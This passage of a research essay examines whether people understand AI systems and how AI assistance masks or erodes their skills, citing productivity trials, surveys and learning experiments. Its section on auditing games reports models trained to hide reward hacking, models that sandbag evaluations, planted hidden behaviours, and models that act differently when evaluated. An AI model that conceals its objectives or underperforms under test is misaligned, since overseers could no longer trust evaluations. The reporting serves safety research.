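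Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they were allowed to use AI actually took 19% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast time savings of 39% and 38%, which were even further off than the developers' estimates. The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so they could record their hours roughly accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether AI saved time. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to compare the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken the other way.

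The slowdown is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for newcomers, though both estimates were statistically compatible with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. Kwa (2026) infers from the volume of code at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output, but this is a personal estimate, and others at METR disagree with it.

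Estimates of the gap between felt and measured speed are now harder to update, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to take part in experiments without it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median answer from 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on more than one question. It could see public output from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

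A developer could be wrong about all of this and still understand every line of her code, so the 19% slowdown isn't evidence that developers don't understand what they build, though people sometimes cite it that way. The trial supports step 1 only by analogy. It shows that years of experience and close contact with the work don't guarantee an accurate view of how it is going.

### What practitioners say about their agents

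Evidence on how well people think they understand AI systems is recent and limited. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% reported partial understanding and one person reported none. Almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

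The study's design can't show whether these figures reflect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel confident when ticking a box but lose that confidence when they have to explain. Survey respondents chose from a short list of ready-made answers, while interviewees typically talked for 30 to 45 minutes and the researchers sorted what they said into levels. The researchers found interviewees largely through their professional contacts, but they also shared the survey on Reddit, LinkedIn and other networks. The survey collected too little background to compare people by seniority or by the tools they used. "Almost half" of 18 is at most eight people. Salerno and colleagues used the survey to see whether the same patterns appeared in a larger group, and they warn against comparing how common the patterns were.

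Nobody tested what either group understood, so the 73% could be right. Another answer in the survey makes this harder to believe, at least for the demanding sense of understanding that the argument uses. Of the same 115 people, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 people both claimed full understanding and had such doubts. This isn't quite a contradiction, as one respondent explained that they understood the technical setup but still wondered what the agent was really doing. But someone who understands an agent's behaviour should be able to predict much of it, and one interviewee described approving an action expecting one thing and watching the agent do another.

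### Illusions shared by a field

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied the results of the older experiments to research with AI. They reviewed how scientists hope to use AI to search and summarise the literature, generate data in place of human participants, analyse data too large or complex for people, and judge papers. These uses attract scientists as a way to overcome human limits on time, attention and objectivity. Messeri and Crockett argue that the same limits make scientists likely to trust the tools too much and to believe they understand more than they do.

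Messeri and Crockett describe an illusion of explanatory depth, much like Rozenblit and Keil's, in which a scientist mistakes a model's successful predictions or fluent summary for her own understanding of the phenomenon. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they forget that a tool reflects the assumptions of its training data and its makers. The researcher with the 400 problems could have all three. She may think she could explain the flat line. She may believe the agent tried every way a model might hide a mistake, when it tried only those that are easy to write as short test problems. And she may mistake a choice about how the grader treats refusals for a neutral fact about the data.

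Messeri and Crockett base their argument on other people's experiments, and they didn't measure how often scientists fall into these illusions. Their main addition to step 1 is that a whole field can share an illusion. If every group asks the questions its tools handle well, no one's results will reveal what they all left out, and colleagues will reinforce one another's confidence.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally suffer from illusions of this kind. Heck argues that all explanations are incomplete, because causes are many and conditions vary, and that a scientist who treats her explanation as provisional isn't deceived about it. This is a fair answer to anyone who counts every gap in an explanation as an illusion, but it applies less well to the researcher at the meeting, who may not have known about the gap.

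### Whether people can correct themselves

Trying to explain how something works can weaken the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain, even though no examiner told them they had failed. Mills and Keil (2004) found that second- and fourth-grade children also recognised, after trying to explain, that they had overestimated their understanding of mechanical devices. The researcher could try this by closing the summary and writing down, step by step, how the grader turns a refusal into a point on the chart.

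To find out whether she understands the code she approved, an engineer would have to explain how it works rather than defend her decision. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes the summary of an experiment on political opinions by Philip Fernbach and three colleagues. Asking people to explain in detail how a policy would work weakened their illusion of understanding it and led to more moderate views, but asking them to list reasons for their preferences did neither. An engineer who justifies an approval by pointing to passed tests is listing reasons, and could keep doing so without discovering that she doesn't know how the code works.

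Trying to explain something exposes a missing step more easily than a false belief. If a faulty assistant had given Piotr the wrong counts, he could still have explained the whole chart without hesitating, and he would have been more confident in his wrong answer afterwards. After their participants had tried to explain, Rozenblit and Keil gave them a test question and an expert's explanation, both of which provided a correct answer to compare against, which trying to explain does not.

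Lower confidence is not necessarily more accurate. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people became less sure of their understanding of one thing after trying to explain something unrelated. Trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, can make someone less sure that she knows how snow forms. So part of the drop must come from a general loss of confidence, which could affect people who understand snow as well as people who don't. That loss might make an engineer more careful, but it would not make her rating of her own understanding more accurate.

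Feedback and incentives have a mixed record. Promising payment did not remove the overestimate in the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback meant to help people monitor their own thinking did not significantly change how well they predicted their scores. The most encouraging sign is in METR's survey, where METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to their having learned from the earlier trial how easily people overestimate the benefit, but says they may have overcorrected or had different work.

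Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. This would be easy to adopt in a laboratory that uses many AI agents. The researcher could write down what she expects the chart to show, and what it would show if the grader left out refusals, before the agent runs anything. A wrong prediction would show her that she had misunderstood something about the experiment. However, she would learn this from the experiment's result, so the check is only as reliable as the agent's report of that result.

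The claim that a person's sense of understanding is unreliable still holds despite all this. The direct evidence is about zippers, and none of these experiments asked people to rate their understanding of an AI system they had built with AI and then tested whether they were right. But people probably don't judge their understanding more accurately when the system is far more complicated than a zipper and an assistant is always available to fill the gaps. The feeling is still some evidence, and when someone says she doesn't understand an experiment, her colleagues should probably believe her.

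A person can learn a good deal about her own understanding without an examiner, by trying to explain the system or by making a prediction that could fail. The claim that verifying understanding takes outside checks is therefore too strong as it stands. Zagzebski's view that understanding is transparent to the person who has it may still hold, at least for people who have made such an attempt. A researcher who tries to explain a chart might go back to the transcripts before she approves the result, but her colleague would still have only her word that she understands the chart.

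## What existing tests of understanding measure

If the colleague at the meeting wants more than the researcher's word that she understands her experiment, he has to give her a task and judge how well she does it. According to step 2 of the argument, every outside check works this way. Researchers mostly test how well people understand an AI system by asking them to explain it, predict what it will do, find or repair a fault in it, or find a property that someone else deliberately trained into it. Code reviews and oral examinations combine several of these tasks.

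| Task | What the person does | What supplies the answer key | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Describes how the system or experiment works | An expert's account | Her account matches the expert's |
| Predicting | States what the model will do on new inputs | What the model then does | She anticipated its behaviour on those inputs |
| Finding or repairing a fault | Names the cause of a failure, or makes a change to stop it | An expert's diagnosis, or whether the failure stops | She identified the cause, or her change works on the cases tried |
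| Finding a planted property | Investigates a model and reports what it hides | The record of the people who planted the property | She found that property |

Nothing in the last column is understanding as the argument defines it. People can pass each of these tests without understanding the system, or fail despite understanding it.

### Explaining

Testing people's understanding by asking them for an explanation requires another explanation to compare theirs with. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, this was an expert's explanation, and few people would dispute how a zipper works. For the researcher's grader, the equivalent would be an explanation from the person who wrote the grading code, but there may be no such person if an agent wrote it.

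Without an expert, examiners can ask several people to explain the same thing and measure how much they agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, recommends this as one of four tests with people. It suggests using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two people give the same label to 80% of items, and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. But people who make the same mistake also agree, so a high kappa doesn't show that any of them is right.

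People can also explain more than their evidence supports. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three standard kinds of explanation for the model's decisions. They generally read the explanations correctly, but when they needed information that an explanation didn't contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, some took a curve showing how the score would change with one factor as evidence of how important that factor was. Seeing more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake.

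In a second study with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues separately measured whether participants understood what an explanation said and whether they recognised conclusions that it couldn't support. Participants were significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chat tool pointed out the limits of each explanation. The researcher's colleague could test for this too, by asking what her chart shows about how often the model admits its mistakes. The correct answer is nothing, because the grader counts refusals together with admissions. Someone who half understands the chart would probably say that the rate has stayed at 80%, when it has fallen to 30%.

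Researchers who publish explanations of AI systems seldom test them on people. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 126 of them, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. The total includes papers that make no claim about human readers, so the 0.7% figure makes the field look worse than it is. But half of the papers that claimed their methods were interpretable to people had not tested that claim with people.

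### Predicting what a model will do

A prediction test doesn't need an expert's account. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers yes when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

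Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used this kind of test in 2020 to find out which methods of explaining a model's decisions help people predict its behaviour. Later researchers have kept the basic two-phase design. In the first phase, a person sees a question, the model's answer and a related new question, and predicts how the model will answer the new one. In the second, the person predicts again after reading an explanation of the original answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps everything else the same in both phases, so a change in accuracy can be attributed to the explanation.

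Barez and colleagues express the comparison as a formula, which they call explanation utility:

usefulness = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose people predict whether a model will hide a mistake on each of 50 new problems, chosen so that it does on half of them. They get 31 right (62%) without an explanation and 38 right (76%) with one, so the explanation has a usefulness of 0.14. If they had got only 25 right (50%) with the explanation, its usefulness would be −0.12, meaning that it made their predictions worse.

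This formula measures the value of the explanation, which can be a poor guide to how well the reader understands the model. Nora, who worked out the flat chart for herself, might predict 48 of the 50 answers correctly with or without the explanation. The explanation's usefulness would then be zero because she already understood the model. To test Nora, an examiner should compare her score with what she could get without understanding the model. On the researcher's original 400 problems, the model hid 20% of its mistakes, so someone who always predicted that it wouldn't hide a mistake would be right 80% of the time.

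In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the two-phase test with 28 people and explanations written by GPT-4. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some general knowledge. Participants had to predict the model's answer, regardless of which answer they thought was correct, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38.

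The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth treat it as a modest benefit but acknowledge that their study was too small to measure small effects well. Some of the gain could also come from seeing the question a second time. Confidence rose much more. After the explanations, people seem to have felt that they understood the model considerably better, though they could predict it only slightly better at most.

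The choice of questions affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Before reading any explanation, participants predicted 82% of answers correctly when the new question only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it overturned an assumption behind the original question. Many of them expected the model to repeat its earlier answer. That guess is usually right when the new question is close to the old one, so people who know only that the model tends to be consistent will pass a test made up only of such questions.

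Explanations from newer models have not clearly done better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested them on cases where a model had made a mistake or behaved oddly, using five AI systems as readers instead of people. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of the five predict what would change the behaviour. After further training, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, presumably because the stronger readers could already predict a good deal from the transcript. People with different levels of expertise might differ in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test this.

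### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Chess allows a cleaner prediction test because a move either matches the program's choice or doesn't. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used this test to find out whether people could learn ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games and plays better than any person. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to plans, which they called concepts. They kept the concepts that contained something missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

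Four grandmasters then solved puzzles chosen to illustrate three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
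| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson to 24 after it. Everyone improved, though the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle. The puzzles after the lesson were different from those before it, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. Nobody took both sets without the lesson in between, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the teaching. No single player's score supports much of a conclusion, but the overall improvement is encouraging.

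The players' written comments show that a correct move can be a poor measure of understanding. After the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, so their answers were marked wrong even though they had at least noticed the idea. Before the lesson, one player earned a full mark for finding AlphaZero's move but only partly grasped the plan behind it. The player missed a queen move in that plan and said afterwards that "it didn't occur to me". On a later puzzle about the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it.

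### Finding and repairing faults

Barez and colleagues define a second formula for faults, which compares how often people fix an error with an explanation and without one:

debugging usefulness = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

In one proposed task, people see a model's faulty output and name the cause. In another, they propose a fix, and the examiner tries it. Checking the fix doesn't require an expert, because the examiner can see whether the failure stops. But a person can stop a failure without understanding it, by trying changes until one works or by suppressing the failure only in the cases the examiner will try. Naming the cause is better evidence of understanding, but the examiner has to know the cause to judge the answer.

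Logic can sometimes determine the correct answers to a test of understanding. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), an experiment from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether 62 people could tell if sets of rules would keep a computer-controlled player in a game of capture the flag out of harm and let it complete its task. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Some participants already knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such languages to check systems.

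On average, participants were right 45% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. They leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on rules that worked and less accurate on rules that didn't. Siu and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the common belief that people can interpret formal specifications well enough to validate a system. The rules were exact and complete, so the difficulty was working out what they implied.

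An overall score can hide a tendency to approve. If 90 of 100 changes to a program are sound, an engineer who approves all 100 is right 90% of the time but catches no faults. An examiner would notice this only by scoring her separately on the ten faulty changes.

### Finding what someone has hidden

An auditing game avoids the need for an expert by creating the answer first. One team trains a property into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the model had a hidden objective. It engaged in reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced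 a technique that makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because in that role it may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

The result shows that teams of people could find this objective, but one member may have spotted the decisive clue when the others would have missed it.

Investigators did much worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during an evaluation. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed under certain conditions, and the other three were harmless, though some had suspicious-looking habits. The three or four investigators had 160 person-hours, and their tools included AI that read the models' transcripts. They classified one model correctly.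 With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Even the one correct verdict in the first phase was partly luck, because the investigators suspected four of the five models. They were 75% confident that this model was underperforming on a computer security task, which was true, but 92% confident that it was underperforming on a set of reasoning problems, which was false. By the end of the second phase, they no longer thought it was likely to be sandbagging at all. Taylor and colleagues partly guarded against lucky verdicts by awarding an outright win only if investigators also submitted evidence that a referee found sufficiently clear, so the game also tested how well they could explain their verdicts.

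AuditBench replaces human investigators with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the exercise many times. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases, but none did as well overall as the best tools that work from the outside.

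The most successful tool produces a lot of text in which something suspicious may turn up, so an investigator can find a planted behaviour without understanding how the model produces it. That is fine for catching a dangerous model, but it makes success weaker evidence of understanding. Investigators also get ten guesses, so they can list familiar faults and hope that one fits. Conversely, agents sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Agents read summaries that described its growing enthusiasm but mistook it for sycophancy.

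Planted properties may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a narrow behaviour into a model changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training could be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues raise the opposite possibility for sandbagging, where a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than one that reasons its way to underperforming and leaves a record of that reasoning. Success in a game is therefore an uncertain guide to how well the same investigators would find a fault that nobody planted.

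### The missing answer key for a model's internals

Nobody has a record to check answers against for most of what happens inside a large model. Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether there is an objectively right explanation of a model's mechanisms. Someone who labels part of a network a "borzoi detector" has chosen one description, at one level of detail, when others might fit the evidence equally well.

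Researchers have run into this problem even with networks that perform well-defined mathematical tasks. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, a family of rules that includes adding hours on a clock face. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them. An examiner using the 2023 explanation as an answer key could have failed someone for giving the 2024 one.

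Experiments on the model can rule out some explanations. If a component is responsible for a behaviour, disabling it should disrupt the behaviour, and disabling everything else should leave much of the behaviour intact. Suppose a model answers 90% of certain questions correctly, but only 18% after researchers disable the component. Barez and colleagues would give the component a necessity score of 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If the model still answers 81% correctly when only that component is working normally, its sufficiency score is 81/90, or 0.9. Both scores are evidence that the component matters, but people with different accounts of what it does could have predicted the same scores.

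A search of a model's internals can also miss mechanisms. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception. There could still be one in the other 70%. Researchers could check their answers properly on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, but passing a test on one of these wouldn't show that someone understood a large model.

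Tests that ask people to predict a model's behaviour avoid this difficulty because running the model supplies the answer. Suppose the researcher predicts that her model will refuse less often if a problem includes a sentence saying that nobody will check the result. Her colleague can give the model the problems with and without that sentence and count the refusals. He doesn't need to understand the model better than she does, or have a theory of why it refuses. Step 2 still holds for this test, but his answer key doesn't depend on another person's understanding. This will matter later in the argument, when the examiners rely on AI.

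A correct prediction is much weaker evidence that she understands the model's internals, since she could have made it from long experience of similar models alone. The colleague can make this less likely by choosing situations unlike any she has seen and asking for her reasons before he runs the model.

An evaluator may need to judge whether a model did what a person predicted. Counting refusals is fairly easy, but *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* notes that no explanation lets people predict the exact wording of open-ended text. Someone who knows that a model's news summaries include the key event can predict that a summary about the start of the 2024 Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how the summary will describe it. A person or another model then has to decide whether the summary matches the prediction, and that decision can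 be wrong.

Running a model also shows only how it behaves under the conditions of that run. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can behave differently during evaluation. If the researcher's model does this, she could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about what it will do after release.

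## How AI assistance weakens these tests

Asking people to explain a system, predict its behaviour or find its faults shows what they understand only if the answers are their own. According to step 3, that condition fails once an assistant can supply the answers. The step depends only on masking, but many experiments that people cite for it are about erosion, which needs a different remedy.

Dana's correct answers about the chart are a case of masking. Erosion would occur if Piotr got used to accepting his assistant's answers and, a year later, understood new experiments no better than Dana does. A laboratory could deal with masking by changing the test, but it would have to change how Piotr works to deal with erosion.

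### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who has passed a test understands the system:

P(understands | pass) = P(pass | understands) × P(understands) / P(pass)

P(pass) is the probability that a person passes, with or without understanding. Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 engineers understand the system they work on. Suppose also that, without AI assistance, 90% of those who understand it pass an oral test, and so do 15% of those who don't, through luck or fluent talk. Then 54 engineers pass with understanding and 6 pass without it, so an engineer who passes has a 90% chance of understanding the system.

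Now suppose everyone has an assistant during the test, and the pass rates become 95% and 80%. If years of using the assistant have also eroded the engineers' understanding, perhaps only 40 of the 100 understand the system.

| Situation | Engineers who understand | Pass with understanding | Pass without understanding | Chance that someone who passed understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
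| Masking only | 60 | 57 | 32 | 64% |
| Erosion only | 40 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Masking and erosion | 40 | 38 | 48 | 44% |

Erosion alone means fewer engineers understand the system, but the test is still informative because a pass doubles the probability that a given engineer understands it, from 40% to 80%. Masking makes the test much less informative even if nobody has forgotten anything, because a pass then raises that probability only from 60% to 64%. If both effects occurred, a manager who tracked only the pass rate would see it rise from 60% to 86% while the number of engineers who understood the system fell by a third.

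Repeating the test with the assistant doesn't help much. One unaided pass multiplies by six the odds that an engineer understands the system (0.9 / 0.15), while an assisted pass multiplies them by about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.8). It would take about ten assisted passes to provide as much evidence as one unaided pass, and only if the results were independent. They wouldn't be if the same assistant supplied all the answers.

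These conclusions depend on the 80% pass rate among people who don't understand the system, which in turn depends on what the assistant can do. The investigators who looked for sandbagging models had AI tools and still got most of their verdicts wrong, so nobody could have passed that test by repeating an assistant's answer. Step 3 is therefore true of only some tests, though it becomes true of more as assistants improve. Failing a test is also still evidence that someone doesn't understand the system. In the masking example, an engineer who fails even with the assistant has only a 27% chance of understanding it.

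### Work that no longer reveals its author

Mentors of open-source programmers have run into masking in practice. Google Summer of Code pairs newcomers with experienced developers, who choose applicants by their written proposals and first contributions. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read the program's private mailing list for mentors and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had picked an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that they couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another mentor's organisation found that setting tasks of varying difficulty no longer distinguished applicants as well as it used to, so it now meets more of them in person, which takes longer.

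Asking questions didn't always help. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got "an AI-generated response". Similarly, the researcher at the meeting answered her colleague by reading out the agent's reply.

Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, and a mailing list probably attracts people with complaints. But the interviews could also understate the problem, because mentors can describe only the cases they discovered. They discovered them by watching people work or talking to them directly, so they could still check understanding, but it took extra work. One organisation left the program because the work had outgrown its capacity.

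Experiments can compare how the same people perform with and without an assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game with AI help in some rounds and without it in later ones. Among 97 participants, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). An examiner who used the assisted scores to predict which of two participants would do better alone would have been wrong somewhat more often than right. Weaker players may have relied on the assistant more, or relying on it may have kept people from learning the game. The correlation can't show which, but in either case the assisted score is a misleading measure of how well people play alone.

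The distortion was smaller in an experiment with logic puzzles. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 adults to put six objects in the right order using five clues. Everyone worked alone at the start and end. During a 20-minute phase in between, two of the three groups could click a button to reveal the position of one object, for a small deduction from their score. The help was simulated and always correct.

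Wu and colleagues then used each person's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone afterwards. The prediction was 0.22 correct placements per minute too high for people who had used the help and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't. The overestimate was only about 6% of the 3.42 correct placements per minute that people who had used the help averaged at the end. But the help button revealed one position at a time, and participants had to pay for it. A free assistant that solved the whole puzzle would presumably make the overestimate much larger.

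Masking and erosion can also show up in the same records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised tests of retention. This is the pattern we would expect from the last row of the table, although the students or their courses may also have changed in other ways.

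### What people learn with an assistant at hand

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports the experiment most relevant to laboratories. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers to learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, and half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that saw their code and could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

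Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though it also calls the gap 17%. The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

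The group with the assistant understood less, but anyone who judged the developers by their finished programs would have concluded the opposite. All 26 people with the assistant completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. Unauthorised AI use also nearly spoiled the experiment itself. In two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, some of them during the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

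The groups differed most on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone reviewing an agent's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that developers without AI learned by making mistakes and fixing them. The median developer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of the additional errors came from misusing Trio's central ideas, which the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI into six patterns of use.

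| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
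| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. Half of the AI group therefore accounts for almost all of its loss. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers, and only two people used the most successful pattern. Whether developers pasted the assistant's code or typed it out made no notable difference, which suggests that effort helps only if it goes into working on the problem.

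The two people in the first row worked much as Piotr does. Like the four who handed everything over, they let the assistant write the code, and an examiner would have had little reason to distinguish the two groups by their finished programs. The groups differed in the questions they asked afterwards.

Simpler tasks give similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?". On the last three, which everyone did without help, this group did worse and persisted less than people who had worked alone throughout. Some of the lower score may therefore reflect a loss of patience rather than an inability to do fractions. Fan reports that across this team's trials, which had 1,222 participants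 in all, the deficit was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

The puzzle experiment gives weaker evidence of erosion. Everyone got faster with practice, but people who could get help cheaply improved by 1.32 correct placements per minute, while those with no help improved by 1.95. This difference is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Accuracy at the end was the same in every group. The clearest difference was in the time spent on each puzzle, which was about 112 seconds for people who had had cheap help and about 92 seconds for those who had had none.

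All of these tests came within an hour or so of the help. Fan cites a study by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. This is some evidence that the loss lasts, at least for people studying something for the first time.

### Assistance that teaches

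The experiments don't show that assistants always leave people understanding less, so laboratories may not always have to choose between speed and understanding. Fan finds effects on unaided performance that range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and they tend to depend on whether the person or the assistant did the thinking.

The best demonstration is a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. According to Fan, students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. They did 127% better in practice, and their exam results showed no detectable loss, though this doesn't show that they learned more than they would have alone. Because Bastani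 and colleagues assigned the tutors at random, differences in the students' motivation can't explain these results.

Other experiments that Fan reviews did find gains. In a study by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, those given an AI assistant while they studied scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later supervised test without it. Most of the advantage remained a week later. It went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. In this trial the AI assessed work that people did, which is the reverse of how the researcher works with her agent.

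Wu and colleagues measured this division of labour directly, as the share of time a person spent on each puzzle before asking for help. People who worked longer on their own improved more. After accounting for this time and for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that how often people asked for help made no difference. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the only assisted players who clearly beat those without AI in the later rounds were the ones who had thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns. Nobody assigned people to think harder in either experiment, so ability or interest could explain part of both results. Fan also points out that, across the whole literature, researchers have randomised what the assistant offers but not how much people think.

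An AI assistant designed to encourage thinking can still fail to teach. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI fact-checking system with 961 people. One version gave a verdict with evidence, and another guided people through the evidence and left the verdict to them. Both made people much more accurate immediately. Ten days later, without the system, people who had used either version judged new claims no better than people who had only read unrelated news. People who had searched for evidence themselves, following written guidance, kept a large advantage. The researchers added this last group in a later phase, so comparisons with it are less secure, but the finding that the guided version had no lasting benefit doesn't depend on them.

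Leaving people to do all the thinking can fail as well. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, students who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students who received direct advice. Many of them apparently couldn't act on the questions. Combining questions with advice worked best. *Designing Against Deskilling* finds that people hand less of the work to the assistant when a related kind of feedback prompts them to monitor their own thinking.

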